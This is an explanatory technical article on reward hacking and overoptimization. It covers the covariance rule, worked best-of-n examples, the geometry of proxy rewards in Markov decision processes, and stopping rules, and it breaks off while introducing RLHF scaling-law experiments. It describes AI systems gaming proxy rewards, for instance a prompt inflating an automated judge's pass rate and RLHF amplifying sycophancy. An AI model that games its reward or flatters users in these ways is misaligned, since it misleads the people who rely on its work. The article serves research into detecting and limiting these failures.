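# When restricting an optimizer raises true value under a misspecified objective

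## Proxies, true value and optimization pressure

An optimizer is a procedure that searches for whatever scores highest on some objective. In machine learning, the objective is often misspecified, meaning that it only approximates what the designers want. For example, a test suite may stand in for correct software, or a model of human preferences for the actual preferences. The approximation tends to hold for ordinary behavior but fail for some of the behavior that an extensive search finds. Restricting the optimizer can therefore produce more of what the designers want. They might stop it early, penalize it for straying from known behavior, or cap the number of candidates it may try. These restrictions can also prevent real improvements. Whether they help or hurt depends on how the objective's errors relate to the outputs that the optimizer comes to favor, a relationship that basic probability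 theory can describe precisely.

### The quantities involved

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action or output. For example, a language model answering a prompt assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. The *true reward* $r(y)$ measures how well an outcome matches what the designers want, and the *true value* of a policy $\pi$ is its expected true reward, $V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]$. The optimizer has no access to $r$, so it uses a *proxy* $\hat r(y)$, a reward or score that takes its place. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model that developers fit to people's preferences between pairs of answers. Optimization starts from a *base policy* $\pi_0$, usually the model before optimization, whose behavior is at least familiar.

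A proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward is numerically wrong but does no harm, because it still ranks every output correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) accordingly counts a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true reward's ordering of outputs. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy through behavior that does badly on the true reward. *Overoptimization* is narrower and refers to the stage at which the proxy still rises while true value falls. Reward hacking can occur without overoptimization. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt exploited an automated judge by adopting the vocabulary it favored. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects,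 a measure of the real task, did not change.

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly the optimizer pursues the proxy. Training steps, the inverse of a penalty's strength and the number of samples all measure it. To say how far a policy has moved under pressure, most of the literature uses the *KL divergence* from the base policy,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

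the expected log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities. It is zero when they agree and grows as $\pi$ favors outputs that the base policy seldom produces. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

The simplest way to apply optimization pressure is *best-of-n*, which requires no training. It draws $n$ outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Many papers give its KL divergence from the base policy as exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true divergence when every output is so improbable that $n$ draws rarely repeat one. It is loose when the base policy gives the top-scoring output a substantial probability. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence can never exceed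 $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as $n$ increases. The bound grows slowly, from 1.20 nats at $n=8$ to 4.55 at $n=256$.

*Regret* is the true value a policy loses relative to the best policy in the comparison, so it depends on which policies are compared. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines the optimal policy as the one that maximizes true reward outright. Someone who can only choose the number of samples $n$ might reasonably measure regret against the best $n$ instead.

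### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, said that an observed statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known later version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise that separates the proxy from the goal, so the selected option's true reward falls short of its score. In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the relationship that held for ordinary cases breaks down. In the causal variant, the optimizer's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything more. In the adversarial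 variant, another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

These have very different implications for restriction. Any inexact measure has regressional error, but that error alone need not make true value fall. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that if the proxy equals a bounded true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, best-of-n never gets worse as $n$ grows. The score exaggerates the gain, but the gain is real, so stopping early gives up true value. A decline requires errors with more structure than independent normal noise.

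### What "restriction helps" can mean

The claim that a restriction helps combines three separate questions. Does the restricted policy have more true value than a policy fully optimized for the proxy? Does it have more than the base policy? Can anyone find the right amount of restriction without seeing the true reward?

When full optimization ends badly, almost any restriction does better, including a ban on optimizing at all. Improving on the base policy is harder, because the proxy must contain some usable information about the true reward, and the restricted optimizer must benefit from that information before the proxy's errors dominate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable maximizer of the proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that for any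 amount of information, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the status quo. This second result is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimization in practice.

### The covariance rule

Suppose an optimizer maximizes the expected proxy minus a penalty for leaving the base policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

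The solution is the base policy reweighted by the exponential of the proxy,

$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda\hat r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda\hat r(y)}.$$

This follows from writing the objective in terms of $\pi_\lambda$, which gives $\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\log Z(\lambda)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)\right]$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. The parameter $\lambda$ controls the optimization pressure. At $\lambda=0$ the policy is the base policy, and as $\lambda\to\infty$ it approaches pure maximization of the proxy.

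How does true value respond to the dial? Take the logarithm of $\pi_\lambda(y)$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log\pi_\lambda(y)=\hat r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat r].$$

An output gains probability exactly when its proxy score is above the current average. Multiplying by $\pi_\lambda(y)\,r(y)$ and summing over outputs gives

$$\frac{dV}{d\lambda}=\sum_y\pi_\lambda(y)\,r(y)\left(\hat r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat r]\right)=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r,\hat r).$$

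More optimization pressure raises true value when the proxy and the true reward have positive covariance under the current policy, and lowers it when the covariance is negative. If true value peaks, it does so where the covariance changes from positive to negative.

The same calculation with $\hat r$ in place of $r$ yields the variance of the proxy, which is never negative. So the proxy never falls along this path, even if true value does, and *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses these two identities to describe a proxy that improves while true value stalls or falls. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the change in true value per extra unit of proxy, $\mathrm{Cov}/\mathrm{Var}$. This ratio is the slope of the ordinary regression line of true reward on proxy, fitted to the current policy's outputs. Developers who check a proxy against the base policy's outputs learn the slope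 at $\lambda=0$, but rather little about the slope at the policy they will end up with.

With many prompts, the derivative is the average of the covariances within each prompt. The optimizer can only choose among answers to a given prompt, so a proxy that only scores easy prompts higher than hard ones gives it no basis for preferring one answer over another, even though such a proxy can correlate strongly with true reward across prompts.

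Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the identity for any bounded statistic of behavior, and they add a version for the total change since the start:

$$V(\pi_\lambda)-V(\pi_0)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(r,e^{\lambda\hat r}\right)}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

This covariance is between true value and the exponential of the proxy, under the base policy. Its sign determines whether the optimized policy has higher true value than the base policy. At small $\lambda$, the sign matches that of the plain covariance between true value and the proxy, provided the plain covariance is not zero. At large $\lambda$, a few very high-scoring outputs dominate the exponential, and the sign can flip.

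They also tested the sign rule on sycophancy, which they define as a model's tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has expressed. For each prompt they generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, then compared the average scores that public reward models gave to the two groups. The endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When they applied best-of-n, sycophancy became more common with larger $n$ on these prompts and less common on prompts where the correcting answers scored higher, as the rule predicts. The experiment covers one behavior rather than true value as a whole, and it tests the direction of drift but not its size.

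### Five outputs and two proxies

Wahi gives an example small enough to compute exactly. The base policy produces five outputs, $a$ to $e$, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so the base policy's true value is 0.3085. Output $c$ is the one the designers want.

Proxy A scores the five outputs 0, 0.45, 0.8, 0.92 and 1. These scores are nearly right for the three common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. Proxy B scores the outputs 0.9, 0.5, 0.85, 0.4 and 0.1. These scores are nearly right except for $a$, a worthless output that the base policy produces half the time.

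For best-of-$n$, rank the outputs by proxy score and let $F_i$ be the total base probability of output $i$ and everything ranked below it. All $n$ draws rank at or below $i$ with probability $F_i^n$, so best-of-$n$ selects $i$ with probability $F_i^n-F_{i-1}^n$. This gives the following values.

| Samples $n$ | Proxy A score | True value under A | Proxy B score | True value under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
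| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under proxy A, true value more than doubles by $n=8$ and then drains away toward 0.1, the true reward of output $e$. Collecting terms shows why the rise is fast and the fall slow:

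$$V_A(n)=0.1-0.5\,(0.5)^n-0.4\,(0.8)^n+0.5\,(0.96)^n+0.3\,(0.995)^n.$$

The two negative terms are the true value lost by still returning $a$ or $b$, and they nearly vanish within about a dozen samples. The two positive terms are the true value the policy retains until it finds $d$ or $e$. They decay more slowly, one halving every 17 additional samples and the other every 138. There is a wide range of $n$ between the two time scales in which optimizing the proxy has produced most of its benefit and little of its harm.

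The covariances show the same pattern. Under the base policy, the covariance of true reward with proxy A is about $+0.10$. Most of it comes from the contrast between $a$, which is low on both, and $b$ and $c$, which are higher on both. As pressure moves probability off $a$ and $b$, the remaining contrast is among $c$, $d$ and $e$, which proxy A ranks in exactly the reverse of their true order. Along the exponentially reweighted path, the covariance reaches zero near $\lambda=6$, where true value is about 0.666. By $\lambda=20$, true value has fallen to 0.398. With proxy B, the covariance starts at about $-0.03$ because the most common output is also the most overrated, so true value does not improve even at first.

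Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the proxy scores, so going from one sample to two changes true value by twice the covariance of true reward with the output's proxy *rank*, which is about $+0.08$ for A and $-0.06$ for B. These signs match those of the covariance with the proxy score itself, as they will unless a few extreme scores account for the whole relationship.

Under proxy A, a cap of 8 samples gives higher true value than either heavy selection or the base policy. A cap of 256 still beats unlimited selection, at 0.18 against 0.1, but is worse than the base policy. Under proxy B, tighter caps always beat looser ones, but none beats the base policy ($n=1$). It would be accurate to report that "restricting the optimizer helped" in all of these cases, whether or not the capped optimizer beat the base policy.

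The best policy on the reweighted path also has a slightly lower true value than best-of-8 (0.666 against 0.680), although best-of-8 is no farther from the base policy (1.11 nats against about 1.15). Exponential reweighting achieves the highest proxy value for a given KL divergence, but not necessarily the highest true value.

Wahi's example also includes a third kind of optimizer, a stand-in for prompt editing that can shift probability only along one fixed direction and only up to a limit. At its full budget, it retains a true value of 0.603 under proxy A, since it can't concentrate on output $e$, but drops to 0.042 under proxy B. Restricting what the optimizer can reach protects against errors outside that reach, but not against an error in ordinary behavior.

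### Other shapes of the curve

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways true value can change as optimization pressure on an imperfect proxy increases: it can improve steadily, improve and then decline (the pattern people usually have in mind), decline immediately, or decline and then improve, which they call "reward grokking". Steady improvement is guaranteed if outputs the proxy ranks higher never have lower true reward, even if the proxy's scores are distorted. Under reward grokking, stopping early can be the worst choice, because the restricted policy may have lower true value than both the base policy and the fully optimized one.

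Khalaf and colleagues go too far when they state that, for any bounded true reward, the curve has at most one turning point. One counterexample has four outputs with base probabilities 0.5, 0.49, 0.0099 and 0.0001, listed from lowest proxy score to highest, and true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1. Best-of-n has a true value of 0.49 at $n=1$, 0.92 at $n=8$, 0.06 at $n=500$ and almost 1 at $n=100{,}000$. The curve therefore turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove instead that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than the plot of mean true reward against proxy rank. If that plot rises to a single peak and then falls, the curve also has at most one peak, and the first decline is a signal to stop. If the plot falls first and rises later, a decline may be only a temporary dip, as in the grokking case.

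Even if true reward changes direction only once along a proxy's ranking, best-of-n may not have a useful peak. Along proxy B's ranking, true reward climbs from $e$ to $c$ and then drops to zero at $a$. The formula for best-of-n peaks near $n=0.5$, but $n$ must be at least 1.

Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a task with a learned reward model, selecting from up to 32 answers per prompt. Only one pairing showed a statistically supported rise and fall. It was on a code-generation task, where accuracy peaked at two samples and was 0.059 lower by 32. On the same task, three other reward models lowered accuracy from the first extra sample. This weakens the case that a rise and fall is inevitable, although 32 answers is modest selection pressure and measured curves under heavier optimization look worse.

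### Finding the amount without the true reward

The covariance rule contains the true reward $r$, so it can't be applied using proxy scores alone. If proxy A in the five-output example were the true reward, every proxy score in the table would be the same, but the best number of samples would be as many as possible instead of eight. Wahi makes the related point that a plateau in the proxy is not evidence of a plateau in true value, which may have been falling for some time.

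Methods that choose how much to optimize therefore use outside evidence. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning procedure finds the point where the marginal benefit of more optimization is zero, using a calibration set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. Gui and colleagues choose a cap on $n$ using answers already marked correct or incorrect. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for halting RLHF training jobs. A rule that halted jobs when the training loss flattened caught 38.3% of those with reward hacking and halted 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss flattens at a similar point in both. A rule that used evaluation results halted 1.5% of the healthy jobs, and 98.3% of the jobs it flagged had reward hacking.

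Outside evidence is also limited. Best-of-n mostly selects from the top $1/n$ of the proxy's ranking, so a defect confined to the top thousandth is almost undetectable until $n$ approaches a thousand. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool of labeled answers can certify a budget $n$ larger than the size of the pool.

A different approach is to set the budget from what one knows about how the proxy came to be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a proxy that rests on $M$ pairwise comparisons. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, then a policy within a KL budget of $K$ nats can gain at most

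$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the base policy. Two separate arguments produce the two terms. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of a choice made blindly can't pick out rewards more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ above average in expectation. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the policy has nothing to go on for the rest. For suitably chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy, the achievable gain grows at the same rate. Their advice is to let $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$, which makes data an expensive way to buy freedom: ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

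Developers can follow this advice without knowing the true rewards when they choose the budget, and in that sense it is a real answer. But it is more a guide to how the budget should scale than to what the budget should be, because $p$ is a stylized quantity that developers have no standard way to measure. The bound also levels off beyond the recommended budget instead of falling. This shows that further optimization can extract no more gain from the data, but the size of the loss from overshooting depends on where the proxy's errors lie, as in the five-output example.

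## Why true value peaks and falls in sequential decisions, and when to stop

Developers rarely know where a proxy is wrong, but they may have some idea of how large its errors are. For sequential decisions, in which each action affects what the agent faces next, they can derive a stopping rule from just a bound on the size of the error. The derivation treats policies as points in space and rewards as directions. This geometry also explains why true value rises and then falls.

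### Policies as points, rewards as directions

The standard model of sequential decisions is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

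$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

A policy's true value is the sum of the true rewards, weighted by these frequencies, $V(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Its proxy value $\hat V(\pi)$ is the same sum with $\hat r$ in place of $r$.

An occupancy measure is a list of $|S||A|$ numbers, so it is a point in $|S||A|$-dimensional space. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that these points fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Its corners are deterministic policies, and on each face the policies never take a particular action in a particular state. A reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy's value under it depends only on how far its point lies along that direction.

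The polytope has only $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions, because the environment's dynamics constrain the frequencies. Part of a reward may be perpendicular to these dimensions, and that part can't affect the ranking of policies. Projecting the rewards onto the polytope's dimensions removes it, leaving $Mr$ for the true reward and $M\hat r$ for the proxy. The angle between $Mr$ and $M\hat r$ is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

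### Whether any proxy is safe to optimize without limit

We would not need a stopping rule if we could find an imperfect proxy that never ranked a worse policy above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if they rank any two of those policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. In one of its examples, a robot earns one unit of true reward for each room it cleans: attic, bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which earns more true reward. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

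If the robot can randomize, the second proxy fails too. Cleaning only the attic, and only half of the time, scores higher on the proxy than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 against 0) but lower on true reward (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a set of policies contains an open region, meaning that every action probability can vary a little, then an unhackable pair of rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards is constant. This is plausible because when two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Allowing only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid the problem, since those sets also contain open regions.

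For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. Along a line, any non-constant reward rises from one end to the other, so two such rewards rank the policies in either the same order or opposite orders. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restricts the set to just two policies, the reference policy and the best policy for a repaired proxy, and derives an unhackability guarantee for that pair.

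Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimization. They also call their definition arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely an optimizer is to move from the better policy to the worse one. Whether true value actually falls depends on the path the optimizer takes.

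### Why the path turns against the true reward

Karwowski and colleagues study *steepest ascent*, which always moves in the direction that gains the most proxy value per unit of distance in occupancy space. Inside the polytope, that direction is the projected proxy. If it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the true reward, true value rises too. Eventually the path hits a face because some action's probability has reached zero. The path then bends and continues along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower true value.

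The simplest useful example has two dimensions. Suppose an agent meets two situations equally often, whatever it does, and can either act or wait in each. Its policies form a square, with the probability of acting in the first situation on the horizontal axis and the probability of acting in the second on the vertical axis. The agent starts at the center. The proxy increases fastest in the direction 30 degrees above the horizontal, so it rewards acting in both situations, but more in the first. Steepest ascent follows this direction until it reaches the right-hand side at a height of 0.79, where the agent always acts in the first situation. From there it can increase the proxy only by moving up that side to the top corner.

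If the true reward points 10 degrees below the horizontal, acting in the second situation is slightly harmful. This true reward is 40 degrees from the proxy. If both rewards have length 1, true value rises by 0.44 on the way to the side and falls by 0.04 on the way up it. A true reward that points 70 degrees above the horizontal is also 40 degrees from the proxy, but with this reward true value rises by 0.44 on the way to the side and by another 0.20 on the way up it. The proxy's values are the same in both cases.

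In larger problems the path can hit many faces. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, so the angle between the path and the proxy can only widen. True value can fall only when this angle and the angle between the two rewards add up to more than 90 degrees. A decline is therefore more likely under heavier optimization and less likely with a closer proxy. In the previous section's five-output example, the early moves likewise raised both rewards, while the later ones raised the proxy and lowered the true reward.

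This explanation applies to steepest ascent in occupancy space. Karwowski and colleagues conjecture that most training algorithms follow roughly similar paths, but training a large neural network moves through its parameter space instead.

### How often true value fell

To see how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments of four kinds: grids that an agent must cross, grids with a cliff it can slip off, environments with random transitions (up to 512 states), and trees. For each environment they drew two rewards at random, took one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimized each proxy at a range of pressures, which they set either by giving the policy a bonus for randomness or by choosing actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their long-run proxy value.

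Their main measure, the *normalized drop height*, is the highest true value at any pressure minus the true value at full pressure. True value is rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. The drop height was above zero in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

Although nearly all of these proxies are hackable in the formal sense, about four in five never lost true value as optimization pressure increased. The exact share depends on the experiment's design, which used random blends as proxies, and people don't make that kind of mistake when they write or learn a reward. Most of the drops were also small, and their sizes roughly followed an exponential distribution. In follow-up experiments on random environments, drops tended to be larger when the angle between proxy and true reward was larger (a correlation of 0.29), and true value tended to peak later for closer proxies. Shorter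 planning horizons made the drops slightly smaller, and the number of states had no significant effect.

### When to stop

Suppose that developers can't see the true reward but can say that its angle to the proxy is at most $\theta$. The admissible true rewards then form a cone around the proxy. If a step makes an angle $\alpha$ with the proxy, the least favorable reward in the cone makes an angle of $\alpha+\theta$ with that step. It falls if $\alpha+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\alpha<\sin\theta$. And $\cos\alpha$ is observable, because it is the proxy gain per unit of distance divided by the length of the projected proxy. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues is therefore to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

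$$\frac{\hat V(\pi_{i+1})-\hat V(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\|}<\sin\theta\;\|M\hat r\|.$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behavior at the next step. The optimizer stops when this rate falls below 17% of its maximum if $\theta$ is 10 degrees, or below 87% if $\theta$ is 60 degrees. Implementations should follow this inequality rather than the pseudocode, which has the loop condition reversed in both the preprint and the conference version (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024).

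In the square, the move up the side makes an angle of 60 degrees with the proxy, so it raises the proxy by 0.5 per unit of distance. With $\theta$ at 40 degrees, the threshold is 0.64, and the rule stops the path before this move. Stopping there avoids the fall of 0.04 under one true reward but forgoes the gain of 0.20 under the other. With $\theta$ at 25 degrees, the threshold is 0.42, and the rule lets the path continue to the corner. This is correct because no true reward within 25 degrees of the proxy makes acting in the second situation harmful.

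No step up to the stopping point lowers true value under any reward in the cone, so the policy there is at least as good as the starting policy, whichever of those rewards is the true one. If the path is concave, meaning that the rate on the left never increases, every later step would lower true value under some reward in the cone, so the rule stops at the last point where this guarantee holds. On a path that isn't concave, the rule may stop too soon, but the guarantee still holds where it stops.

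Karwowski and colleagues also state that this point has the highest worst-case true value on the path. That is true in the square but not always in higher dimensions, because the reward under which the next step would lose value may not be the one under which the policy has gained least so far. For example, with a third situation the policies fill a cube. If the proxy's three components are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33, and $\theta$ is 25 degrees, the rule stops at the second bend, where the smallest gain under any admissible reward is 0.613. At the end of the path it is 0.617. The difference is tiny here, and it doesn't affect the guarantee against a fall.

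They bound the regret of the stopped policy as well. For rewards of length 1, with $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi_n$ the stopped policy, $\pi_\star$ the best policy for the true reward and $\Omega$ the polytope,

$$V(\pi_\star)-V(\pi_n)\le \mathrm{diameter}(\Omega)-\|\eta^{\pi_n}-\eta^{\pi_0}\|\cos\theta.$$

The diameter is the largest possible difference in true value between two policies, and the second term is the gain already made. The proof treats all movement as running straight along the proxy, so the bound is reliable only up to the first bend. The bound is also loose. At the first bend in the square, it allows a regret of 0.97, while the actual regret is 0.14 when the true reward points 10 degrees below the horizontal.

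### Optimizing for the worst case directly

A stopping rule can only choose among the policies on one path. Karwowski and colleagues also show how to find the policy with the highest worst-case true value among all policies. If the true reward has the same projected length as the proxy and lies within $\theta$ of it, that policy maximizes

$$\hat V(\pi)-\tan\theta\;\|M\hat r\|\;\|\eta^\pi_\perp\|,$$

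where $\eta^\pi_\perp$ is the part of the occupancy measure, within the polytope's dimensions, that lies at right angles to the projected proxy. Behavior of this kind earns nothing on the proxy but might cost true value, so the objective penalizes it, and more heavily the less the developers trust the proxy. The objective is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave, so any local maximum is also a global one.

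### The price of the guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in the same environments. They knew the angle between the two rewards because they had constructed both. The rule eliminated every drop but also lost a good deal of true reward, as the following percentages show. Each range covers the two ways of setting optimization pressure, and "path" is a grid with a penalty-free route to the goal.

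| Environment | Mean loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

Results varied widely around the averages. In the random environments, half of the runs lost almost nothing, but some runs in every environment lost nearly everything. In other runs, the rule did better than full optimization, by as much as 62%. Losses were smaller when the angle was small.

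Early stopping often lost more true value than it saved, even where full optimization would have lowered true value. For these cases, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the loss from early stopping to the size of the drop, with an intercept of 0.388 and a slope of $-1.863$. The line crosses zero at a drop of about 0.21, so on average the rule helped only when full optimization would have lowered true value by more than a fifth of its range. The fit is rough (it explains 23% of the variance), but it agrees with the square, where the rule gave up 0.20 under one true reward to save 0.04 under another.

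In these experiments, restricting the optimizer lowered true value on average compared with letting it run. In return, developers get protection against a fall in true value and assurance that the final policy will be no worse than the starting one. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method when avoiding a decline is essential.

### Where the angle could come from

The guarantee holds only if $\theta$ is at least as large as the true angle. Setting it higher than that makes the rule stop sooner than necessary. If $\theta$ is too low, the result can be as bad as full optimization. In the square, developers who assume 25 degrees when the angle is really 40 will keep optimizing after true value starts to fall.

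Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate the angle $\theta$. For a learned proxy, developers might estimate it from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data. If they have an expensive way of evaluating true reward, such as expert judgment, they can estimate it directly. The projected angle is a sensible quantity to estimate because it belongs to a family of distances between rewards, which *STARC* (2023) analyzes, that bound worst-case regret from above and below. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

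But the angle gives equal weight to every direction in occupancy space, including those that describe behavior no one has observed. Suppose the projected rewards have 100 components of equal size, and the proxy has the wrong sign on 10 of them. The angle has a cosine of 0.8, which makes it about 37 degrees. If the base policy never produces the behavior that those 10 components describe, a comparison on its data will suggest an angle of zero.

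Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the angle with something easier to observe, the correlation between proxy and true reward on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They then maximize the worst-case value over all true rewards with a given correlation. Their objective has the same form as the one above, with the correlation as the cosine of the angle and distances weighted by the reference policy's visits. The method guarantees nothing about behavior that the reference policy never shows, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad that behavior could be. In five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than an earlier method from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which penalizes changes in occupancy. This is expected, because their policies were trained to maximize worst-case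 return. Liu and colleagues also report higher average reward and lower variance over a large range of correlations.

The original stopping rule is also hard to compute because it needs occupancy measures, which developers must calculate from the environment's dynamics or estimate from many runs. Exact steepest ascent is infeasible in moderately large environments, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Karwowski and colleagues approximated the path even in their own tests. Using a learned model of the dynamics adds further error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, even with the correct reward, if two models of the dynamics rank policies differently, they will rank some pair in opposite orders on any set of policies containing an open region, unless one model makes all policies equally good. No later work appears to have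 tested the stopping rule at a larger scale.

### Stopping to improve the proxy

The losses in the table come from stopping permanently. Developers could instead use the rule to detect when the proxy is no longer accurate enough to continue. Karwowski and colleagues outline a procedure that optimizes up to the threshold, obtains a better proxy with a smaller $\theta$, and resumes. Each step is safe for the same reason as before. They argue that if the angle shrinks toward zero, the procedure needs only finitely many improvements and ends at the best policy for the true reward. The polytope has finitely many faces, so below some angle the proxy and the true reward no longer conflict on any of them.

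The procedure assumes a supply of increasingly accurate proxies, each with a valid bound on its error, which human feedback does not normally provide. Iterated RLHF, in which developers refit the reward model between rounds of optimization, is a looser version of the procedure used in language-model training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that overoptimization decreased with each round as the reward models came closer to the simulated true reward, and that improvements leveled off after three rounds.

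## Overoptimization curves measured in language models

In the small environments of the previous section, the experimenters defined the true reward, so they could measure how much of it each policy earned. With a language model, the true reward is how well an answer meets people's wishes, and measuring it means paying people to judge thousands of answers. Most measured overoptimization curves therefore use a large reward model in place of human judges.

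### How RLHF produces its proxy

RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers, which gives them the base policy. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to the choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}},$$

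so the reward model learns scores whose differences predict people's choices. In the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), adjusts the policy to produce answers that score highly, often with a KL penalty. The reward model learned from answers that the base policy or a similar one wrote, but the last stage moves the policy toward answers of other kinds.

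### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as their "gold" standard. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the researchers always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against each proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold score, which the optimizer never used. They rescaled gold scores so that the base policy averaged 0 with a variance of 1.

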